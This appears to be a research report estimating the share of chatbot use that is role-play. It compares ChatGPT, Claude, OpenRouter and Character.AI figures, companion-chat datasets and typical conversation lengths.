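Chatterji and colleagues sampled messages that people sent on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 2024 and June 2025. They left out business and education accounts, which probably raised role-play's share a little. They also left out logged-out users, people who had opted out of having their chats used for training, people who gave an age under 18, deactivated and banned accounts, and deleted conversations.

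Most of these other exclusions probably lowered the figure. People who write explicit scenes have more reason to delete their chats and opt out of training than people who ask for unit conversions. Young people also use ChatGPT heavily, with those aged 18 to 25 sending about 46% of the messages from adults who gave their age. If teenagers role-play more than adults do, leaving them out lowers the figure further, although teenagers who gave no age or a false one are still in the sample.

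Software removed personal details from each message. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then sorted the message into one of 24 categories based on its text and up to ten earlier messages, each cut to 5,000 characters. The examples of games and role-play in the model's instructions include talking to a Klingon and asking a dungeon master (the narrator of a fantasy game) to describe a cavern. If a conversation had several purposes, the instructions required the category that best fitted the latest message. A request for a drawing of an inn in the middle of a role-play scene would therefore count as an image request.

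The result was 0.4%. In June 2025, people sent about 2.6 billion messages a day on these plans. If 0.4% of those were games and role-play, that is over 10 million messages a day, roughly four times as many as WildChat's visitors sent in the whole of the first release. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a "very small" proportion of people use ChatGPT for "parasocial relationships". Even 1% of its 700 million weekly users would be seven million people.

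Chatterji and colleagues also report that 1.9% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection, and they treat both figures as evidence that companionship is rare on ChatGPT. Their examples of these messages include one from a user who feels worried and another from a user whose wife is angry with him. Both users speak as themselves to an ordinary assistant, so these examples aren't role-play. But some of the 1.9% could come from companion chats in which the request that set up the character is more than ten messages back. If a tenth of those messages did, role-play's share would rise by almost half, to about 0.6%.

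A second classifier sorted the same messages by whether the user was asking for something, wanted something done, or was doing neither. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* calls the last group "expressing", puts it at 11% of use, and says it usually involves personal reflection, exploration and play. A role-play message such as "I push open the tavern door" would probably count as expressing. However, relationships and role-play together make up only 2.4% of messages, so most of the 11% must be something else, such as greetings and thanks. Expressing grew from just under 8% of messages in July 2024 to 13.8% in late June 2025. Role-play may have grown too, but the published figures don't show this.

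Requests for a story or poem fall under a separate category, writing fiction, which Rediff's *How The World Uses ChatGPT* (2025) puts at 1%, rounded to a whole number. Fiction and role-play together are therefore between about 1% and 2% of messages. This is the nearest ChatGPT equivalent to WildChat's 34%, or 7.1% when only one conversation per user is counted. The total leaves out some fiction, because a request to tighten a pasted-in chapter would count as editing, which is 11% of use and also includes essays and speeches.

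OpenAI checked the classifier against labels from three of its staff on only 149 WildChat messages. The classifier agreed with the staff's majority choice at a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.47 between pairs of staff. This check covered only seven broad topics, so the accuracy for games and role-play is unknown. The classifier chose self-expression, the topic that contains role-play, less often than the staff did, which suggests that the 0.4% figure is somewhat low. The staff may have missed some role-play too, because they saw the user's last message and a one-sentence summary of the earlier conversation, but not the chatbot's reply.

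OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular release called Signals, based on 100,000 messages a month. OpenAI says the classifier's instructions are the same as in 2025, but the public data give only the seven broad topics. Role-play is now counted under self-expression, along with greetings and relationships. Neither OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, nor its *From asking to doing* (2026) gives a separate figure for role-play.

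The monthly sample would be large enough to estimate the share of messages that are role-play. At the old rate, it would contain about 400 role-play messages, giving a margin of error of about 0.04 percentage points before OpenAI adds noise for privacy. OpenAI has not published such an estimate, so the 2025 figure remains the latest for ChatGPT.

The Signals documentation helps interpret the older 0.4% figure. OpenAI weights messages only to match the number sent each day, and no weight exceeds 1.5. The chart notes in the 2025 study describe the same kind of daily adjustment, with no correction for conversation length, so the 0.4% is close to a share of conversations.

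### Claude and Copilot

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that companionship and role-play together make up less than 0.5% of conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%. These categories are very different from OpenAI's, even though the figures look similar.

Anthropic analysed the conversations with Clio, its tool for studying how people use Claude without exposing individual chats. A language model answers preset questions about each conversation, or describes its topic in a sentence without names or other personal details. Clio then groups similar descriptions, and a model writes a name and summary for each group. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reproduces the questions used in this study. The study began with 4,459,238 randomly chosen conversations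 held on free or Pro accounts from 6 to 18 April 2025.

Anthropic first used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to identify and remove conversations that were mainly for producing content, including cover letters, social media posts and "non-interactive fictional stories". The instructions gave interactive sexual role-play as an example of what to keep, so this step at least roughly separates role-play from fiction co-writing. The model then labelled the remaining conversations as counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, romantic role-play, sexual role-play or other, with as many labels as applied. Anthropic then dropped any role-play with fewer than four messages from the user. That left 131,484 conversations in the six named categories, or 2.9% of the original sample.

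The list has no label for any other kind of role-play. If a user questioned the innkeeper about a murder, without any romance, the conversation would be labelled "other" and would not be counted. Anthropic's "less than 0.5%" therefore omits most of what people do in adventure games, mysteries and fan fiction scenes. Companionship is a broader category, since it includes seeking friendship from a character that the model plays. Conversations with Captain Ruiz would count if the user wanted company, but perhaps not if the user mainly enjoyed the sea stories.

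Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit content and trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play. A user who asks for a scene and gets two refusals will often leave before sending a fourth message, so the four-message minimum excludes the attempt from the count. The figure of less than 0.1% therefore mostly measures how much of this role-play gets under way on Claude, and is a poor guide to how many people want it.

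Labelling errors could also make up a large part of such a small figure. If the model wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in a thousand as romantic role-play, those errors alone would add up to 0.1%. Anthropic found a group of conversations labelled romantic role-play that probably belonged under interpersonal advice, because they seemed to be about improving real relationships. Its staff also checked the labels on 100 conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and agreed with the model on the type of conversation 84% of the time. But a sample of 100 would probably contain few or no romantic role-plays, so this check is weak evidence of how accurate that label is.

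In WildChat, 2% of the people who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of it. Anthropic looked for a similar concentration, found no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any category, and concluded that power users don't drive its results. That is fair as a description of the sample, but the check counts only sampled conversations. If Anthropic had sampled one conversation in fifty, someone with fifty companionship chats in the two weeks covered would typically have appeared once, but would still have contributed fifty times as much to the category's expected total as someone with a single chat.

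Counts also depend heavily on the category chosen. In another Anthropic analysis, about 6% of one million Claude conversations were requests for personal advice, according to a University of Michigan article. That is twice the share of all affective conversations in the earlier study, but the advice category extends well beyond emotional support. Its most common subjects included health, careers and personal finance. The article gives no figure for role-play.

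The closest evidence for Microsoft's Copilot is Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison with WildChat, but role-play isn't one of the comparison's thirty subject areas. The creative writing and adult content categories could each contain some role-play, but both contain other things, so there is no Copilot figure comparable to ChatGPT's 0.4%.

### OpenRouter

OpenRouter sells access to more than 300 models from many companies. Its customers include individuals and software developers, and one account can belong to an app with many users of its own. Aubakirova and colleagues had records of which model handled each request, how many tokens went in and out, and what category OpenRouter had assigned, but they had no access to the text of any request.

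OpenRouter assigns categories to about 0.25% of requests, drawn from customers who let it analyse their prompts in exchange for lower prices. The data includes billions of requests, so chance errors should be tiny even at 0.25%. A bigger concern is that some kinds of customers may be more likely to agree than others. A role-play app with thin profit margins might welcome the discount, while a company handling private documents would probably refuse it, and that difference alone would raise role-play's measured share.

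The classifier is a Google service that sorts the first 1,000 characters of a prompt by subject. It gives each subject a confidence score from 0 to 1, and OpenRouter discards any subject that scores below 0.5. Nearly 60% of the role-play tokens come from the subject "Roleplaying Games". A question about the rules of such a game could easily get this label even though nobody is playing a character, while a conversation with an artificial girlfriend who lives in a present-day flat might not get it.

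Adult content accounts for another 15.4% of role-play tokens, and "Writers Resources" for 15.6%. The PDF of the study includes adult content in the role-play category, while the web version lists it separately but still gives it as 15.4% of role-play. Some requests have several labels, which may explain the overlap. If the proportions on open-weight models match those on the whole site, removing adult content would reduce the 52% to about 44%, and keeping only role-playing games would reduce it to about 31%.

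Most of the study's charts also leave out requests that fit no main category. If the chart behind the 52% does this too, role-play's share of all open-weight tokens is lower than 52%.

The 52% figure covers only open-weight models, which handled about 30% of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Role-play on these models was therefore about 16% of all tokens (52% of 30%). Proprietary models, available only through their makers' services, had about 42% of role-play tokens at the time, and open-weight models had the other 58%. Role-play on both kinds of model was therefore about 27% of all OpenRouter tokens (16% divided by 0.58). This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different weeks, but it describes the site better than 52% does.

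Role-play's share of use varies greatly between models. Aubakirova and colleagues report that role-play, casual chat and other entertainment often make up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while role-play is a very small share of Claude's. Programming grew from about 11% of all OpenRouter tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year, though the starting figure is less reliable because OpenRouter began consistent labelling only in May 2025. Growth in programming lowers role-play's percentage even if people role-play as much as before, so we can't tell from these shares whether the amount of role-play on OpenRouter rose or fell.

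A few large customers could also move the totals. In May 2025, one account caused a visible spike in the use of software tools across the site. A popular role-play app joining or leaving could presumably raise or lower the role-play figures without any change in how people use chatbots.

### How re-sent history inflates long chats

By late 2025, the average OpenRouter request contained more than 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens. Over 90% of the tokens were therefore text sent to the model, and in a long chat most of that text is earlier messages being sent again.

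Suppose a role-play has 100 turns, each adding 300 tokens of new text from the user and the model. The finished conversation contains 30,000 tokens, about a third the length of a typical novel. But each turn also re-sends all the earlier text, which adds 300 × (0 + 1 + 2 + ... + 99), or 1,485,000 tokens. The model therefore processes about 1.5 million tokens in total.

Limiting how much history the app re-sends lowers the total. The last column of this table is calculated as if the app re-sends only the latest 20 turns, or 6,000 tokens.

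| Turns | Tokens of new text | Processed with full history | Processed with the latest 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 16,500 | 16,500 |
| 40 | 12,000 | 246,000 | 189,000 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 1,515,000 | 567,000 |

The 100-turn chat adds as many tokens to the count as 5,050 separate one-turn questions with its full history, or 1,890 with the limit. The app also sends the character card with every turn, so a 1,000-token card adds another 100,000 tokens over 100 turns.

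Most role-play requests on OpenRouter probably come from chats that are shorter than the full-history example, or that the app has trimmed. In that example, a 100-turn chat with nothing trimmed, the average request would re-send nearly 15,000 tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues describe prompts in every category other than programming as fairly short.

Counting in tokens understates role-play relative to programming, because programming prompts are longer. Aubakirova and colleagues found that they average three to four times the length of general prompts. If programming is half of all tokens, role-play is 27%, and programming requests are 3.5 times as long as all others, role-play would be about 42% of requests and programming about 22%. The gap would probably be wider in messages typed by people, since a coding agent can send many requests after a single instruction, whereas a role-play app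 usually sends one for each message.

### Where erotica goes

Gupta and colleagues object that company reports leave out erotica or fold it into other categories. The published methods partly bear this out.

None of OpenAI's 24 categories is for sexual content. Judging by the category descriptions, an explicit story would go under writing fiction, and an explicit scene with a character would go under games and role-play. Those two categories together hold no more than about 2% of messages, so they can't include much explicit material. About 10% of WildChat's English conversations were explicit. ChatGPT could match that only if the classifier put most explicit material in other categories, such as editing, or if the sampling rules removed it.

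An undercount caused by the sampling rules is harder to rule out. Suppose that one in five of the excluded conversations was role-play, fifty times the published rate of 0.4%. The excluded conversations would then have to make up about 18% of all traffic on personal plans to bring role-play's true share to 4%. Chatterji and colleagues report that people who weren't logged in were a minority of users, but they don't give the size of the other exclusions. A tenfold undercount seems unlikely, but the true share could easily be double the published one.

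Anthropic counts sexual role-play openly and instructs the model not to hesitate over sensitive subjects. Written erotica, however, would be filtered out at the first step with other content creation, and Anthropic doesn't report how much there was. OpenRouter counts adult content as role-play, which makes that category larger.

### Why the figures differ

The gap between ChatGPT and WildChat is probably mostly due to their different users. Suh and Chang, using a category similar to OpenAI's, classified 3.0% of WildChat conversations as role-play, more than seven times the ChatGPT figure. Chatterji and colleagues ran their own classifier on 100,000 WildChat messages and released the labels, which allows a direct comparison. If about 3% of those messages are labelled as games and role-play, the gap is almost entirely due to the users, but if the share is much closer to 0.4%, OpenAI's classifier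 is stricter than Suh and Chang's.

OpenRouter's data is further evidence that the amount of role-play depends more on the users than on the models. By the estimate above, proprietary models handled 42% of role-play tokens, or about 11% of all tokens on the site. Since these models handled about 70% of all tokens, roughly 16% of their traffic was role-play. OpenAI and Anthropic find less than 1% on their own apps, though neither counts in tokens. Developers can use OpenRouter to build character apps on the same companies' models. People who want to talk to a character regularly may also go straight to a companion app, which would leave fewer of them on ChatGPT.

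The choice of definition has the largest effect on Anthropic's figure. That figure counts role-play only if it is romantic, sexual or a source of company, so its similarity to OpenAI's 0.4% is largely coincidence. Adding written fiction raises ChatGPT's total from 0.4% to between 1% and 2%, and counting only role-playing games lowers OpenRouter's from 52% to about 31%. Even the narrowest OpenRouter figure is at least fifteen times the broadest ChatGPT one.

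Some of the remaining gap arises because the ChatGPT figure is a share of conversations and the OpenRouter figure is a share of tokens. Suppose every role-play on ChatGPT lasts 20 turns, every other conversation lasts 4, and each turn adds the same amount of text. Counting the history re-sent with each turn, a role-play then uses 21 times as many tokens as another conversation, and 0.4% of conversations becomes about 8% of tokens. To reach 52%, every role-play would have to last about 73 turns, which seems far too long for an average on a general assistant. Even with a generous allowance for length, role-play's share is several times as large on OpenRouter's open-weight models as on ChatGPT.

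The effect of content rules is hard to separate from differences in who uses each service, because people who want explicit scenes move to services that allow them. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that looser filters are one reason role-play is so common on open-weight models. Proprietary models' share of role-play tokens on OpenRouter fell from about 70% in May 2025 to about 42% by late October, which fits this explanation. But cheaper and better open-weight models also came out during those months, so filters may have had little to do with the change.

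## Companion and character apps

People who regularly talk to a character often use an app designed for that, and most of the counts so far leave these apps out. Conversations on Character.AI and Replika run through each company's own app and servers. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M could not include them because their creators recorded only their own sites, and ShareChat collected links from five other products. Some apps rent models from companies such as OpenAI through a developer service, but the ChatGPT count covers only messages that people typed into ChatGPT on personal plans. OpenRouter is a partial exception, because some of its customers are apps.

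### How the apps work

On Character.AI, a user makes a character by filling in a form. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a study of the site's characters, reports that only a name and a greeting are required. The creator can add a tagline, a description and a longer definition, and all of this text serves as the character card. Characters are public unless the creator changes the setting, so one person's card can start millions of other people's conversations. On Replika, each user customises a single companion.

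The character starts the conversation. In *PIPPA*, a public dataset of Character.AI conversations, Gosling and Dale (2023) reproduce a card for a survival game set in a frozen world. In the greeting, the character tells the player that they have a backpack and a knife, are hungry, and have just noticed smoke at a campsite, then asks what they do next. The definition also includes a sample exchange in which a player asks what is in their inventory. This character is a narrator, and Kieserman and colleagues found other cards that define a whole family or classroom.

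The greeting has already set the scene and given the user a part in it, so the user can type "I walk towards the smoke" without asking for role-play. Users can also describe a character of their own to play, which Character.AI calls a persona.

Character.AI users can "swipe" to get a different reply, and many character apps also let users edit the model's replies. A log of only the final replies can therefore leave out the model's mistakes. Suppose a user is talking to a character called Captain Ruiz, and the model's first three replies have her apologise, which is out of character. If the user swipes past those and keeps the fourth, the log would omit all three mistakes.

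The thread has no natural end, and a user can return to it for months. Once it is too long to re-send in full, one common solution is to send the latest messages along with stored notes about the user. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which released ten people's full histories with AI companions, shows why this is hard to get right. In a random sample of their messages, only 3.4% needed anything from outside the exchange in progress. But when a message did depend on the past, the relevant part was a median of 2,157 messages back.

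An app that sent only recent messages would therefore seem to remember well on most days, but then be unable to tell whose wedding the user was talking about. Notes can also cause mistakes, as in one of Behnam and colleagues' examples, where an incorrect note leads the companion to congratulate the user on a job they were unsure about.

### Users, time and messages

Nearly all public figures for Character.AI come from the company. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026), a study of young people who use the app, quotes some of them, as does The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. ABC Color's *Character.AI* (2026) carries an AFP interview with Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, which is investor research, cites a traffic figure from the company and its infrastructure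 partners.

The latest user count dates from October 2026, when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection. Praveen Kumar Lenkala reported it in an article about the filing for the Telugu edition of the *Hindustan Times*.

| Figure for Character.AI | Date | Type of source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 20 million monthly users, 75 minutes a day | By late 2025 | Company, quoted by Blake and colleagues |
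| 20 million monthly users, 80 minutes a day | Undated, mid-2025 or later | Chief executive, quoted by The Decoder |
| Almost 20 million monthly users | March 2026 | Chief executive, quoted by ABC Color |
| Over 1 billion queries a day | Undated, probably 2026 | Company and partners, quoted by Sacra |
| About 12 million active users | October 2026 | News report on the bankruptcy, by Lenkala |

The 75- and 80-minute figures probably describe people who open the app on a given day, since an average over all monthly users would be much lower. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the one independent check. It surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. On a six-step scale of daily use, the average answer fell between "10–30 minutes" and "31–60 minutes". Averaging the steps of a scale understates the heaviest users' time, so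 the true mean could be close to an hour. Even so, 75 minutes looks high for adults, though it may be right for the whole user base if teenagers spent longer on the app.

The billion queries are harder to interpret, because Sacra doesn't define a query. A re-roll or a safety check that the user never sees could count as one. The company's costs give a rough idea of what a query could be. Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment* (2026) reports, from court documents, that Character.AI spent about $56.1 million on computing between January and August 2026. That is about $231,000 a day, or roughly two hundredths of a cent per query if there were a billion a day. A small, efficient model could write a reply for that price, but the price is low enough to suggest that some queries need less computing than a reply does, or that traffic had fallen below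 a billion a day.

Kieserman and colleagues say that Replika and Chai have millions of users but give no dates or message counts, so any comparison of scale has to rely mainly on Character.AI.

### Limits on minors

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats, and the ban took effect on 25 November. The company launched a replacement called Stories the same day, according to Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*. In Stories, a player picks two or three characters and a genre, writes or generates a premise, and makes choices as the plot branches. Early in 2026, Meta announced that teenagers would lose access to the AI characters in its apps until a revised version was ready, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*.

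Blake and colleagues read 4,172 self-introductions by Character.AI's most active fans, posted on the app's official server on Discord, a chat platform. Half gave an age between 13 and 17 and a third gave no age, so about three-quarters of those who gave an age were 13 to 17. If the same were true of all 20 million monthly users, removing minors under the ban would have left about five million.

But more than three months after the ban, Anand still gave a figure of almost 20 million monthly users. Minors may have been a much smaller share of ordinary users than of the Discord server's members. Some minors could also have stayed, either by getting past the age check or by using Stories, which would presumably still make them monthly users.

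By October 2026 the number was about 12 million. That would be a fall of 40% if it also counts monthly users, but Lenkala doesn't say whether it does. These figures also don't separate the effect of the age limit from other possible causes. Playtech reports that users had noticed more advertising, limits on use and changes to the available models, and that the company had simplified the models behind some conversations to save money.

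The change in what minors can do is clearer. A Stories game is still interactive fiction, but it has no free-form thread, so a teenager can't use it to talk to one character every evening for a month. Rule changes can also affect adults' conversations very quickly. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, and *Me and My Bot* (2026) describes users flooding Reddit with posts about grief and betrayal. Any estimate of the share of romantic or sexual role-play on these apps therefore needs a date. The two main sets of Character.AI conversations that outsiders have analysed both predate its ban on free-form chat for minors.

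### What the conversations contain

Outsiders have four main datasets of conversations from these apps, all of which depend on users agreeing to share. The newest study of donated conversations is *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

| Dataset | Conversations | How researchers got them |
|---|---|---|
| Gosling and Dale | 25,940 on Character.AI, with 1,254 characters | Volunteers from a role-play community, from December 2022 |
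| Zhang and colleagues | 4,664 sessions on Character.AI, from 237 US adults | Paid donations from people who had taken the survey |
| Chu and colleagues | 496 transcripts from Character.AI and 57 from Replika | Donations to an earlier study |
| Behnam and colleagues | 27,218 messages from ten people's histories | Released from a companion app's records, with consent |

The PIPPA volunteers belonged to the community around PygmalionAI, a group that trains open role-play models and wanted the conversations as training data. They used a script to copy their chats from Character.AI and could keep those chats out of the public release. The most common labels on the characters are anime, fantasy and action, which Gosling and Dale attribute partly to the number of anime fans in the community.

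Creators choose these labels, and a character can have several or none, so the labels can't be used to calculate what share of conversations are romance, adventure or fan fiction. A user might have a long romantic conversation with a character labeled "fantasy", for example. Because the conversations are public, anyone could sort a sample of them into these categories.

Zhang and colleagues sorted conversations by content. They recruited participants through Prolific, a site that finds people for paid studies, and required them to have talked to at least three characters. About a fifth of those who completed the survey also donated chats, for a further $20. Donors exported their chats with a browser extension and could remove sensitive parts before sharing them. One language model then summarised each session, and another sorted the summaries into themes.

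Emotional and social support appeared in 80.3% of sessions, romantic and intimate role-play in 68.0%, and risky or dark role-play in 30.7%. Adventure and fan fiction have no separate themes, so most of both presumably fell under the broader theme of collaborative storytelling and character role-play.

A session could have more than one theme. The two largest shares add up to 148.3%, so at least 48% of sessions had both themes. For example, a scene in which a boyfriend character comforts the user after a bad day would fit both.

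The 80.3% also includes support inside a story. In one example, the user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy during an ongoing conflict, which sounds much more like a fantasy plot than a real person's trouble. In another, the user describes a difficult childhood and neglectful parents. Both count toward the same theme, so the share of sessions in which people wanted help with their own lives could be well below 80%.

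It is also unclear whether the donors used chatbots more intensively than people who didn't donate. The paper's text says they did, but its regression table shows the opposite. Donors contributed about twenty sessions each on average, so a few people with hundreds of romantic sessions could have raised the 68% considerably.

The same study shows how much a survey's wording affects the results. When participants had to choose one main reason for using character chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship. Anand gave AFP a similar figure in March 2026, saying that under 10% of users treat Character.AI as a companion and most come for fiction, storytelling, tutoring and coaching. But when Zhang and colleagues asked participants to describe the relationship in a few keywords, 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "partner". The question offered "friend" and "partner" as examples, along with "system" and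 "tool", which probably raised that figure.

Chu and colleagues wanted to study how chatbots respond to sincere distress, so they removed transcripts in which the user was narrating a story or playing a fictional character, as well as those with little beyond a greeting. These filters removed 80% of the Character.AI transcripts but only 18% of the Replika ones. Fictional role-play therefore made up at most 80% of the donated Character.AI transcripts, and probably less, because some of those removed were too short.

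The gap between the apps is plausible, because people tend to speak to Replika as themselves. In the survey *Digital Companionship* (2025), most Replika users treated it as a friend, while most ChatGPT users treated it as an assistant. This report still counts a chatbot friend with a name and a manner as role-play, so Chu and colleagues' filter removes only one part of the role-play.

When Chu and colleagues divided the Character.AI transcripts that passed the filter into two groups by content, one group was about personal disclosure and the other was about coding help. They found no sign of distress, help-seeking or strong beliefs in about two-thirds of users' turns, although that figure also includes conversations with GPT-4.1 from a controlled study. A session can count as emotional support because of a few exchanges, even if most of it is small talk.

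A character's role is a weak guide to what people talk about with it. *Beyond Her* (2026) sorts the characters in logged chats into mentors, supportive friends, romantic companions and antagonists, though the word "companion" hardly fits antagonists. *Frictionless Love* (2026) codes 8,207 interactions with AI companions by both role and type of conversation. Even when the companion was a soulmate, only 34% of the interactions centred on romance.

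### What users say they do

Two studies from 2026 use text that Character.AI's users wrote about the app or for it. Kieserman and colleagues collected the cards of 5.76 million characters and examined 2,468 in English, made up of 1,468 of the most popular and a random sample of 1,000. An intimate relationship with the user, from a secret crush to a marriage, was set up by 63% of the popular cards and 51% of the random ones. A clearly non-intimate relationship, such as a family one, was set up by 5% of the popular cards and 6% of the random ones, and the rest left the relationship open.

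They also read 2,078 Reddit posts, in which users described two main activities, intimate role-play and exploring a story or fictional world. Some users went to parent-like characters for comfort. One said they used characters to replay situations that had triggered mental health episodes, because nobody could get hurt.

Of the under-18s who introduced themselves, 59% said they had created at least one character. Besides the introductions, Blake and colleagues analysed 148 Discord posts by minors. Many of these users used a single character as the setting for scenes with several people in one chat. One 14-year-old made a troupe of travelling actors, and a 13-year-old made an adventure camp. Another 14-year-old made characters for role-play, but also vented to them and sometimes just caused chaos with them. These accounts help explain the overlapping themes in the donated chats, since the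 same person may want a story at one time and comfort at another.

Accounts like these can't be used to calculate shares of use. The 63% is a share of popular cards, and a card shows only what its creator wanted to happen. A user can ignore a boyfriend character's flirting and ask him about homework, and Kieserman and colleagues say they can't report how people actually interacted. Their count also weights every card equally, although one popular card had fewer than six million exchanges and another had more than 840 million.

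Posts are even less representative of how people use these apps, because people post when something breaks, changes or upsets them. *Technically Love* (2026) sorted Reddit posts about companion AI by theme. About 31% of the posts concerned technical problems and 26% concerned platform rules, while only 6% described intimate relationships with a companion.

Researchers' choices also affect the mix. About 830 of the 2,078 Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues collected were about addiction, because they included a forum on that subject and searched other forums for the word. Screenshots are selective too. *AICompanionBench* (2026) gathered 43,851 snippets of Replika conversations that 7,074 Reddit users had posted, and those users presumably chose the funny, touching or alarming ones.

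Surveys with better samples can give shares of people, but not of conversations. Blake and colleagues' Business Standard article *How do teens use AI companions?* cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 47% of US teenagers used AI for fun and 12% for emotional support or advice. Those figures cover AI in general, not just character apps.

### Character apps beside ChatGPT

Games and role-play made up about 10 million of the roughly 2.6 billion messages people sent on ChatGPT each day in mid-2025. Character.AI has not published a comparable count of its users' messages, and its nearest public figure is its billion queries.

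The estimate below starts from the number of users instead. Published figures don't show what share of monthly users open the app on a given day, so the shares in the third column are assumptions.

| Estimate | Monthly users | Active on a given day | Messages each sends | Messages a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 million | 20% | 11 | 26 million |
| Middle | 20 million | 30% | 32 | 192 million |
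| High | 20 million | 40% | 75 | 600 million |

The estimates of 11 and 32 messages a day come from the ten people in Behnam and colleagues' dataset. On average, a user and their companions exchanged about 63 messages per active day, of which the user sent about 32. But two heavy users account for 73% of all the messages, and the median total was only about 22 a day, with about 11 from the user. The sample is very small, and the people in it may not have used Character.AI at all. The estimate of 75 is based on the assumption that people spend the company's figure of 75 minutes a day on the app and send one message a minute.

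Even with eight million daily users, the high estimate, a billion messages a day would average 125 per user. That seems too many, which is another reason to think that queries include re-rolls or background tasks.

Character.AI's counters give a rough minimum for its traffic. The site shows how many message exchanges each character has had, and the median for Kieserman and colleagues' 1,468 popular characters was 28.8 million. At least half of them had that many, which makes at least 21 billion exchanges by August 2025. That averages about 15 million a day since November 2021, when Blake and colleagues say the app launched. This leaves out millions of other characters, and traffic in 2025 was presumably well above the average since launch. If the counter includes the characters' messages as well as the users', the minimum falls to about 8 million a day.

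The low, middle and high estimates are about 3, 19 and 60 times ChatGPT's 10 million. Some Character.AI messages, such as the coding help that Chu and colleagues found, aren't role-play, and ChatGPT's true share could be double the published one. If half the messages in the low estimate weren't role-play and ChatGPT's figure were 20 million, ChatGPT would have more role-play messages. But that requires several unlikely assumptions at once. It is much more likely that people sent several times as many role-play messages on Character.AI as on ChatGPT, at least before Character.AI's user numbers fell in 2026.

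Leaving out these apps therefore makes a large difference to any estimate of role-play's overall share. If every message on Character.AI counted as role-play, adding its traffic to ChatGPT's would raise role-play from 0.4% of messages to about 7% in the middle estimate (range 1.4% to 19%). Replika, Chai and the other apps would raise it further. Whoever owns Character.AI could narrow that range considerably by publishing a count of daily users and a definition of "query", without revealing any conversations. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company expected to complete a sale by late November or early December 2026, and that users could still export their chats in the meantime.

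## Length and turn structure compared with task conversations

To convert role-play's share of conversations into its share of turns, we need to know how many times longer role-play conversations are than others. The example in the first section used 16 for illustration. Published lengths suggest that the average chat on a character app has about 4 to 25 times as many turns as the average conversation with a general assistant. The range is wide because a few enormous chats dominate the averages and because the baselines differ. Typical chats on character apps are much closer in length to typical assistant conversations.

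### How long ordinary conversations are

WildChat conversations average about 2.5 turns. Zhao and colleagues report that 41% have more than one turn and 3.7% have more than ten. Zheng and colleagues report an average of 2.0 turns for LMSYS-Chat-1M. At least half of the conversations in each log end after a single answer.

These averages include any role-play in the logs. If 3% of WildChat's conversations were role-play (the share Suh and Chang found) and those averaged 20 turns, the rest would average about 2.0 turns.

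Conversations are longer in some newer logs and shorter in others. ShareChat conversations average 4.6 turns, with a median of 2 and a few that run into the hundreds. Yan and colleagues found that length varied widely by product, from 1.4 turns on Perplexity, which people use much like a search engine, to 5.3 on ChatGPT. These are conversations people chose to share, and private ones may well be shorter. The newer WildChat release averages only 1.6 turns. Its users' messages average almost 2,000 tokens, which suggests that much of the drop comes from automated requests with no follow-up.

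Conversations in which the user does reply are longer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* counts pairs of a model's answer and the user's next message, and finds an average of 3.3 pairs per conversation in WildChat and 6.9 in ShareChat. A conversation has one more turn than it has pairs, so these averages correspond to about 4.3 and 7.9 turns. The WildChat figure is roughly consistent with the first release, where conversations with more than one turn must average about 4.7 turns if the published figures are right.

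ShareGPT, the oldest log of shared conversations, also has a long tail of very long conversations. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) examined about 88,000 ShareGPT conversations and found that 28% ended after one turn and about two-thirds within five, but some had more than 700 messages.

Conversations can still be short when a chatbot has been given a role. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covers 900 conversations between students or other users and 35 chatbots that educators had set up with their own instructions. The median conversation had seven messages, or three to four turns, and lasted 3.2 minutes.

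### How long companion chats are

Most published lengths for companion chats count each message as a turn. PIPPA, for example, has 1,049,015 messages in 25,940 conversations, or 40.4 per conversation, which matches the average of 40.41 "turns" that Gosling and Dale report. The table halves these figures to make them comparable with WildChat's.

| Conversations | Median turns | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|
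| WildChat, first release (Zhao and colleagues) | 1 | 2.5 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng and colleagues) | 1 | 2.0 |
| ShareChat (Yan and colleagues) | 2 | 4.6 |
| Character.AI, PIPPA (Gosling and Dale) | 5 | 20 |
| Character.AI, paid donations (Zhang and colleagues) | Not given | 50 |
| Character.AI, filtered donations (Chu and colleagues) | 16 | 32 |
| Replika, filtered donations (Chu and colleagues) | 15 | 282 |

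The donated chats average about 100 messages per session (464,687 messages across 4,664 sessions), or about 50 exchanges if each exchange is one user message and one reply. Donors chose which chats to share, and a few very long ones could have raised the average a lot.

Half of the chats in PIPPA have no more than about five turns, while the longest has more than 5,700. Many people evidently try a character, exchange a few messages and leave. The same seems to happen on Replika, where Chu and colleagues' transcripts fell into two groups by content, brief introductions to the app and long venting and role-play. With only 47 transcripts, a few long ones can produce a mean of 282.

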